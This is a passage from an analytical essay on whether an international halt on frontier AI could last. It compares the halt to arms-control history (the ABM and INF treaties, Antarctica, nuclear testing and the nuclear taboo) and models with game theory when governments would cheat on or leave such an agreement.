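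Russia did retaliate in one way, announcing on 14 June 2002 that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The United States lost little immediately, because START II had never taken effect. But around 2010, Russia began deploying a new missile of the kind the treaty would have banned.

### The dispute over the ABM Treaty's value

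Supporters of withdrawal doubt that the ABM Treaty ever worked as intended. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group that favors missile defense, argues that American defenses have not started arms races and that American restraint did not lead opponents to stop building offensive forces. The Cold War record gives this some support, since Soviet strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to about 10,000 by the late 1980s while the treaty was in force. But nobody knows how many the Soviet Union would have built if it had also faced a growing American defense. The companion agreement, SALT I, also capped only launchers, so both sides could put more warheads on each missile.

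The period after 2002 is also hard to interpret. Russia's deployed strategic warheads kept falling for years, contrary to predictions of a new arms race. But missile defense made later agreements harder to reach. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defenses. Russia wanted legal limits on those defenses, but the Obama administration refused because it was sure the Senate would reject any treaty that included such limits.

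In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. His account deserves some skepticism, because leaders often blame rivals for their own weapons and work on the glider appears to have started in the 1980s. Still, it is hard to see a reason to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile except to get around missile defenses.

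The United States has built 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, less than half the number that Clinton wanted Russia to accept. An amendment to the ABM Treaty could have allowed them, if Russia had agreed and the Senate had approved. The treaty was out of date by 2001, but it ended because neither Russia nor the Senate would accept an updated version. Withdrawal did the United States little harm while Russia was weak, and more after Russia recovered, by which time Bush had left office.

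### What the INF Treaty eliminated

The INF Treaty had its origins in the SS-20, a Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe from deep inside the Soviet Union. NATO responded by planning to deploy American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles arrived in 1983, came back in 1985 and accepted a complete ban in 1987.

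The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

The inspections were new for both countries. Each could send teams at short notice to check that the missiles were gone, twenty times a year at first and ten by the end. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

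The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the treaty provided for only thirteen years of inspections, which ended on 31 May 2001. This limit made sense if the main task was to verify the destruction of existing missiles. Once inspections ended, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to learn whether the other was secretly developing new ones.

### The 9M729

Russia complained about the INF treaty before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. In 2007 Putin pointed out that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel were all acquiring or developing missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up. He did not mention China, which had more of these missiles than any country he listed. That October, Moscow and Washington jointly invited other states to join the ban, but none did.

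According to American intelligence, Russia had by then started work on a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed a party to test a sea-launched or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said in 2018 that Russia had used this rule to fly the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

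The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014 without naming the missile. Russia denied any violation and asked for details. The treaty's commission for resolving disputes met in November 2016, for the first time in thirteen years, but did not resolve the dispute. In late 2017 American officials named the missile, and Russia then admitted it existed but insisted its range was legal. In January 2019 the Russian military showed a canister and launcher to foreign officers and reporters and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometers. American officials did not attend because a missile's range cannot be determined by looking at its canister.

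The United States never published the data behind its case, so outsiders could not check it. But the evidence persuaded US allies, and NATO foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia was in violation. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, which, if correct, means the Russian figure was false.

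Russia also made accusations, and the most serious stemmed from the end of the ABM Treaty, which had left the United States free to plan missile defenses in Eastern Europe. The site it opened in Romania in 2016 used a version of the Mk-41, a naval launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Russia argued that putting this launcher on land made it a banned launcher. The United States replied that the site lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. An inspection might have settled the dispute, but inspections had ended by then.

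### China and the withdrawal

Russia's violation of the INF Treaty does not fully explain why the United States left. Obama's officials believed for years that Russia was violating the treaty, but they chose to stay, hoping to bring it back into compliance. By 2018, Washington was giving more weight to China, which had never been a party. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. John Bolton, who became Trump's national security adviser in 2018, had complained in 2014 that the treaty constrained the United States in East Asia but not China. In October 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave, and objected that the treaty did not include China.

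In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty, citing Russia's breach, and gave six months' notice under the exit clause. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The notice presented the breach as the extraordinary event that justified leaving, so it was both the trigger and the legal ground. The underlying change was the spread of the same missiles to states outside the treaty, above all China. Leaving on that ground alone would not have been easy, since NATO supported the withdrawal because Russia had cheated.

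Russia and the United States had therefore come to resent the treaty for much the same reason. If American intelligence was right, Russia responded by cheating while remaining a party. The United States later dealt with the same problem by withdrawing openly.

### Russia's moratorium and its end

After the INF treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy the missiles it had banned in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the idea almost immediately, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 missile (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the missile. In 2020 Putin offered inspections in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland.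 The United States showed interest in talks on missile limits in January 2022, then broke them off when Russia invaded Ukraine.

By 2024 the US Army was taking a new ground launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for exercises. Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 launcher and can fire Tomahawks, which suggests that Russia's old worry about the Mk-41 was at least technically reasonable. In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and on 1 August 2025 Putin announced that mass production had begun.

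The moratorium ended three days later. The Russian Foreign Ministry said in a statement reported by TASS, the Russian state news agency, that American missiles were moving toward de facto deployment in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, told reporters that Russia no longer considered itself constrained in any way, according to Sputnik News' *Russia Removes Restrictions on Deploying Ground-Based Missiles* (2025). The voluntary moratorium had officially lasted six years, though according to the United States, Russia was violating it from the first day.

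### The dispute over the INF Treaty's value

Trump's officials regarded the INF Treaty as a limit that only the United States still obeyed. The Congressional Research Service links the decision to withdraw to a wider belief in the administration that arms control restricted American flexibility too much and other countries too little. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had signed the treaty, and George Shultz, who had negotiated it as Reagan's secretary of state, publicly opposed leaving. Other critics pointed out that the United States could already threaten Chinese targets from ships and aircraft, and that no Asian ally had offered to host land-based missiles. They also expected withdrawal to free Russia from a legal obligation and let it share the blame with the United States.

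The critics were right that the United States had no urgent use for the missiles, since Typhon did not reach Asia until almost five years after the treaty ended. It is less clear that staying in the treaty would have restrained Russia much. Russia's four or five battalions had far fewer missiles than the hundreds the Soviet Union once had, and the need for secrecy may have kept the number down. The Oreshnik came after the treaty, but the Pentagon describes it as derived from a missile that Russia was testing in the early 2010s.

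The INF Treaty was arguably more useful when it ended than the ABM Treaty was at its end, because the danger to Europe that it addressed had returned. But it was also working less well, since one of its two parties was violating it and neither had a right to inspect the other.

### What an AI halt would share with them

A halt on frontier AI that included China from the start would avoid a complaint that helped end the INF Treaty, that the treaty did not bind China. But if any capable state stayed outside the agreement, members could still argue that they were giving up something their competitors were free to build.

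The case for leaving the ABM Treaty would carry over to AI with few changes. Bush could point to a new danger from someone other than Russia and a forbidden technology that might protect against it, without claiming that Russia had cheated or that the original bargain had been foolish. A future president could likewise argue that criminals or a hostile state were using AI to attack hospitals and power grids, and that only an AI system above the limit could stop them. It may not take much to make such an argument persuasive. In 1998, one North Korean rocket test, together with an expert report, did a great deal to sway Congress.

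A shift in power could also weaken a halt, even if relations were good. Bush's officials could leave the ABM Treaty with few consequences because Russia was in no position to respond. If one of the two leading members of a halt fell into a long economic decline, politicians in the other might ask why their country should keep accepting limits for the sake of a weaker rival.

Governments could avoid other causes by drafting a halt differently. They could keep inspections going for as long as the ban lasts, whereas the INF Treaty let its inspections expire first. They could also allow technical limits to change without a new Senate vote, which might have saved the ABM Treaty from its deadlock in the 1990s. The MIRI draft has a procedure for changing its thresholds, though the United States and China would both have to agree. The 9M729 problem is harder to prevent through drafting. A state could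 divide a large training project into several runs, each below the threshold, and combine the results, much as Russia allegedly combined two kinds of flight test.

The biggest difference is that, if MIRI is right about ASI, a state that left a halt would be in danger from its own project as well as from its rivals' projects. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, the danger came from Russia's possible response, and Russia could respond slowly because its missiles would get through American defenses for decades. The danger from a state's own project would be a reason to stay that neither earlier treaty offered, but it would persuade only leaders who believed in it. The remaining members would also have less reason to be patient than Putin had in 2001, since a rival that reached ASI first might leave them no later chance to respond.

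## Restraints that have lasted half a century

Three other restraints have lasted at least twice as long as the ABM and INF treaties did. States have kept Antarctica free of military bases since 1961, the United States, Russia and Britain have kept their nuclear tests out of the atmosphere since 1963, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Whether these restraints are good news for a halt on AI depends on why they lasted.

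### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Seven of them had claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. Article IV protects all positions on these claims, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), so claimants could keep their claims without other states having to recognize them. The treaty bars new claims, military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. In return, every member can do research anywhere on the continent and knows that its rivals are not fortifying it.

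Compliance with the Antarctic Treaty is easy to check. Members may inspect any station at any time, and a military base would be hard to hide on a continent with so few buildings. The treaty has also survived war between its members. British and Argentine diplomats kept meeting under it in 1982 while their countries fought over the Falkland Islands, which lie north of the treaty area.

The mining ban came later. In 1988, after six years of talks, the members agreed on a convention that would have regulated mining. It needed the support of every state with a claim, and in 1989 France and Australia refused to join. The members instead banned mining altogether in the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which took effect in 1998.

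This ban does not expire in 2048, though the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls that belief a common misconception. The members corrected it in a 2016 resolution that reaffirmed the ban, as Tracey recounts in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Only the procedure for amending the ban changes in 2048. Until then, an amendment needs the unanimous agreement of the states with voting rights. Afterward, any of them can call a review conference, but an amendment would still need ratification by three-quarters of the voting states, including every state that had a vote in 1991. Even then, the ban would continue until a binding set of rules on mining was in force. The one way around these requirements is that any member may leave the protocol, on two years' notice, if an amendment passes but does not take effect within three years.

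So far the ban's members have given up very little by keeping it. Ice more than a kilometer thick covers most of Antarctica, and nobody has shown that a company could mine there at a profit. The ban will face its first hard test if extraction becomes profitable. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard claims that Russian survey ships were prospecting for oil and gas, though Russia has described the work as scientific.

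### Nuclear testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried to stop nuclear testing in 1958, when they paused tests while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was more successful because it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. It ended most of the fallout that was turning up in milk and children's teeth, while allowing governments to continue developing weapons. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

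The treaty did not ban underground tests because such a ban was difficult to verify. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive debris across borders, where other countries can collect it, but underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Negotiators who wanted to ban them too could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. France and China stayed outside the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

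Underground testing mostly stopped in the 1990s, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place since 1945, but fewer than twelve of them in the past three decades, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. By January 2026, the world had gone longer without a nuclear test than at any time since the first nuclear explosion in 1945 (Lendon, *Good news*, 2026).

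The big powers stopped testing partly because they had found other ways to maintain their weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the test ban forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction but allows experiments that stop short of one. In 1993 President Clinton set up a program to maintain American warheads through such experiments and other scientific work, and told officials to preserve the ability to resume testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* argues that the United States had more to lose than any other country from a return to testing. The United States had conducted 1,030 tests to China's 45, so a general halt preserved its large lead in data.

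### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

This restraint came under serious strain on 29 October 2025, when Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. He accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. A week later Putin ordered preparations for Russian tests, though his deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if the United States did first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

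In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and hiding its activities by "decoupling" (NDTV's *China Conducted Nuclear Tests A Week After Galwan Clash In 2020*). Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. In the best conditions it can weaken the seismic signal about seventyfold, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about four tons. Robert Floyd, who heads the body that monitors for nuclear tests, told reporters in April that its network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. That claim is much more reliable for ordinary tests than for small ones in a well-built cavity.

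The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since Trump's announcement. In March 2026 a State Department official said there was no decision yet on what a testing program would look like, but did not rule out full underground explosions (Republic World's *Top US Official Does Not Rule Out Resuming Underground Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026)). On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off a large chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the explosives sat in a cavity about 300 meters down to imitate decoupling, and that the US government had still not made clear whether nuclear explosions would follow.

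The moratorium has therefore lasted despite an American president's public order to end it, at least for a year. But it is weaker than the gap in testing since 2017 suggests. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023, and the Trump administration has said it will not seek American ratification (Kimball 2025). If the American charge against China is true, one of the three largest nuclear powers was already cheating. A few explosions of that size would not have shifted the nuclear balance much, though, which is one reason the moratorium can last despite doubts about compliance.

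### The non-use of nuclear weapons

No treaty commits the nuclear powers never to use their weapons, but none has used one in war since August 1945, even when it was losing. Everyone would know if one did. By holding back, each has avoided setting a precedent that others might follow. The restraint has survived the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis, fighting between India and Pakistan, and Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, Trump rejected the idea of using nuclear weapons there when reporters asked him (RBC-Ukraine's *Глава організації з заборони ядерних випробувань застеріг США та Росію*).

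Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, is the obvious explanation for why the two superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other. It explains less well why they did not use them against countries that had none. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm filled this gap. She studied American decisions about using nuclear weapons against Japan and in the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars. In 1945 officials hardly debated whether to use the bomb. By 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were complaining of a taboo on atomic weapons and saying they would have to destroy it. Tannenwald treats such complaints as good evidence, since these men wanted the option of using the weapons and felt constrained. By 1991 leading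 officials regarded nuclear use against Iraq as close to unthinkable, though Iraq could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The United States may also have held back in these wars because nuclear weapons would not have been very useful. A group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear strikes in Vietnam would achieve little and could expose American bases to the same kind of attack. Before the 1991 war, General Colin Powell commissioned a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops and found that destroying a single division would take a large number of weapons. By then the United States also had precise conventional bombs. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo was the only cause, and four cases from one country cannot show how much it contributed.

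### How strong the taboo is among Americans

Polls about the atomic bombing of Japan seemed to support Tannenwald, though they didn't measure what people would accept in a new war. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the bombing. By 2015, only 56% told the Pew Research Center that it had been justified.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a made-up news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the president could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, and civilian deaths were the same either way. When the conventional strike was just as likely to work, about 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, about 39% preferred the nuclear one, and at 45% about half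 did. Most people preferred not to use nuclear weapons when both strikes were equally likely to work, but many were willing to use them when a conventional strike looked less likely to succeed.

Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), an experiment modeled on the choice Truman faced. Respondents read that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that the invasion that followed had stalled. The president could push on to Tehran, which would probably kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. Of those told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred to drop it, as did 48% of those told it would kill two million. In both versions, about 59% said they would approve if the president dropped it. Another group read about a conventional bombing that would also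 kill 100,000 people, and about two-thirds preferred that to the invasion. So there is some special aversion to nuclear weapons, but it changed the preference of only about one respondent in ten.

These were answers to a questionnaire, and people might react differently to a real war and pictures from Mashhad. Also, presidents and generals make the decision, and Tannenwald's best evidence concerns them. But the experiments count against the hope that voters would punish a president for breaking the taboo, so the non-use of nuclear weapons may depend on a fairly small number of officials.

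### Valuable technologies that societies declined

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for restraint outside the military. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists fourteen, of which the group has investigated three. It estimates a large value for all three:

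| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid pandemic |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |

The group calls the other eleven plausible. They range from human genetic engineering to chlorofluorocarbons, which states phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Because AI Impacts was looking for examples of restraint, its list cannot show how often a tempting technology goes unused.

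These sums show that people sometimes forgo a great deal of value, but most of it would have gone to the public. For example, a drug company that sped up a Covid vaccine by a month would have saved many lives without earning much more. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the researcher Rick Korzekwa calls uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

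Geoengineering also shows that one prominent dissenter can end a research norm that depends on a small profession. Scientists largely avoided the subject for three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold, though nobody has yet deployed it on a large scale.

### Whether the same causes would protect a halt

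The Antarctic mining ban suggests that a ban lasts easily when nobody has much use for what it forbids. Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that ASI could be such a case, because it is worth nothing to its builders if it would probably kill them, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. But a government that doubted the danger would think ASI enormously valuable, and companies would keep encouraging that view. Antarctic Treaty members banned mining before there was a mining industry to object, whereas AI companies already exist and have investors.

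Substitutes would do more to help a halt last. Existing models and narrow systems would stay legal, much as underground nuclear tests did after 1963, and could provide many of the benefits people want from AI. But Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, suspects that giving up systems that are both general and autonomous would mean losing more of those benefits than advocates of narrower tools hope. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but writes for himself.) Warheads also only have to keep working, which laboratories can confirm without a test, whereas businesses and armies will want more capable AI every year.

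Deterrence would be less reliable than with nuclear weapons, because a state that secretly built and controlled ASI might be able to prevent retaliation. Rivals would have to act earlier, for example by sabotaging each other's projects. Carlsmith doubts this would be stable, since sabotage would stop working once countries learned to defend against it.

Norms may be the best hope for a long halt, but they would start from a weak position. The nuclear taboo grew after people had seen Hiroshima, and even then Eisenhower was trying to get rid of it eight years later. No comparable event has shown people the harm ASI could do. People would also have to condemn something that looks ordinary from outside, because, as AI Impacts points out, a data center training an AI can be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Inspectors could help distinguish the two by monitoring chips, but this wouldn't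 reveal research into better algorithms. Carlsmith cites the difficulty of verifying limits on that research as one reason to expect trouble sustaining a halt for decades.

The nuclear restraints could also survive some failures, as the 1963 treaty did even though France and China stayed out of it. AI Impacts warns that norms and regulation as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough if a single AI system can endanger everyone.

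## Incentives to cheat or leave

A government that has joined a halt will be tempted to cheat secretly or withdraw openly whenever it expects to gain more than it would lose. Game theory offers a rough way to work out when that happens. The payoffs below stand for how much a government values each outcome. They are all illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

### When the threat of retaliation works

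In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two states chooses between holding back and building. Each gets R if both hold back and P if both build. If only one builds, it gets T (for "temptation") and the other gets S, the worst payoff. T is larger than R, and P is larger than S, so each state does better by building no matter what the other does. Both therefore build and get P, even though both prefer R.

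States that face this choice every year have a way out, because each can threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Permanent restraint is then worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

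With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so even a government that cared half as much about next year as about this one would comply. If T rises to 20, the threshold rises to about 0.89.

A government also puts less weight on the future if it expects the agreement to collapse, which gives it more reason to cheat now. Suppose it discounts the future by 5% a year and sees a 3.3% annual risk that the halt will collapse anyway, the rate estimated earlier from the ABM and INF treaties. Its effective weight is then about 0.92, only just enough when T is 20.

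Slow detection has a similar effect. If the other side takes three years to notice, the cheater collects T three times before punishment starts. The required weight then rises from 0.5 to 0.79 when T is 5, and from 0.89 to 0.96 when T is 20.

The formula also assumes retaliation. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly fits this description, since the United States stayed in for years after it first complained about Russia's missile. Any government would have some reason to hesitate, because it would give up its own chance of returning to R if it raced.

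### When a lead would be final

Retaliation requires a later round, and there might not be one after ASI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a commentator with the opposing view, Hunter Ash, who says that if you lose, you can't "suddenly build your own in retaliation".

Suppose that cheating has a probability *q* of producing a permanent lead worth T every year, and that otherwise the other side finds out and retaliates. The condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If T is 20, even a perfectly patient government would cheat if *q* were above about 11%. Patience no longer guarantees restraint, because a patient government also values a permanent lead more.

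Some powerful people do see AI as a prize of this kind. Trump has claimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once imagined an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the kind of advantage they had after the Soviet collapse (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*). By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to pace itself and for eventual cooperation with China (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S.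 and China will never trust each other on AI*).

Others doubt that a lead would be decisive. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from an opponent with ASI. They also cite writers who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. If these doubters are right, the losing side could still retaliate, and the ordinary repeated game would apply. But a government that wrongly believed a lead would be decisive would be just as tempted to cheat or leave as if it were right.

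### How the perceived chance of disaster changes the choice

So far, a state that builds ASI has always kept control of it. Suppose instead that success is worth 20, disaster costs 100 and continued restraint is worth 3. If the rival is holding back and the chance of disaster is *p*, building is worth

20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20 − 120*p*

This is more than 3 only when *p* is below about 14%. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 20% values building at −4 and prefers restraint. If its estimate falls to 10%, for whatever reason, building is worth 8 and it prefers to build, even though it still believes it could cause a catastrophe.

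Estimates of the risk from AI fall on both sides of the 14% threshold. Scher and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei, who put it at 10–25%. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. These figures describe AI development in general, not one government's secret project. The threshold also depends on the payoffs, and would be under 2% if disaster meant a loss of 1,000.

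The choice also depends on what the rival is doing. Suppose that losing to a rival's safe ASI costs 20, that each state is equally likely to finish first if both build, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The payoffs to one state are then:

| What the two states do | 10% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It builds and the rival holds back (T) | 8 | −4 |
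| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 3 |
| Both build (P) | −10 | −20 |
| It holds back and the rival builds (S) | −28 | −36 |

At a 10% risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the prize is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. At 20%, it is an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt. Neither state wants to build while the other holds back, so an agreement can last without punishment if each is confident that the other is complying. But each would still build if the other did, because a state that held back alone would still be exposed to a disaster caused by its rival, and to its rival's victory.

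With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival is doing the same. If it thought there was a 35% chance of a secret foreign project, it would start its own, even though it expected a one-in-five chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

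### Who sees a prize and who sees an assurance problem

People who doubt that a halt is possible usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion working toward artificial superintelligence.

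In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reply that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. If ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to go to war before anyone gets it, and states that put survival first should fear losing control of it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post that quotes Ash, reaches a similar conclusion with a model much like the one in the table. In that model, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt.

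Much of this disagreement is about how large the prize is and how likely disaster is, so both sides could be right about different governments. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both kinds of game in one model, along with beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add differences in strength between the two states. In their model, a state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses avoids that risk and might still build ASI safely later. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, one version of their formulas gives these results:

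| How bad catastrophe is, compared with the value of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

A weaker state with only a one-in-five chance of winning when both sides make the same choice would join a pause only if it considered catastrophe at least 3.1 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times for equal states. The stronger state would agree at almost any ratio, because it expects to win anyway and has little to gain by rushing. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI also favors a pause. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8.

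Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been through peer review, and it models a single choice. In a twenty-five-year halt, governments would have to make that choice repeatedly as their relative strength and their beliefs about the danger changed. They might also learn more about how to build ASI, which in this model would make racing more attractive.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections should help in both games, since they deter cheating and reassure states that want to comply. Yet rivals seldom agree to them, and Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). In their model, one state could arm secretly, and another could respond by arming or attacking. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating. But if they also expose its military weaknesses, the second state may do better by breaking the deal and exploiting them.

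Coe and Vaynman show that without this second problem, the two states could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, by making inspections intrusive enough that cheating wasn't worthwhile. So on this account, the obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors might see, rather than the fear of cheating by itself.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a striking case. It had suspended its programs to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Almost all the obstruction involved sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the facilities of his Special Security Office, which was in charge of both hiding the weapons programs and keeping him alive. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons,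 and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so spies could check compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused to let inspectors in. In 1932 its Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

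The INF Treaty shows that states can sometimes agree on inspections despite concerns about secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than they would weaken it.

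The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't mean that the trade-off caused all of that spending. Their theory is also better at explaining which agreements states make than how long states keep them. Japan, for example, left the agreement limiting battleships even though the limits were easy to monitor.

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets looks severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst when the banned activity is small or quick, resembles civilian work, or shares a site with other secrets. The chips that could train a forbidden model might also be analyzing intelligence or running a company's most valuable software, and the MIRI draft would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military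 AI Risks* (2026) calls greater openness about military AI a seemingly "insurmountable hurdle" for the leading powers for now.

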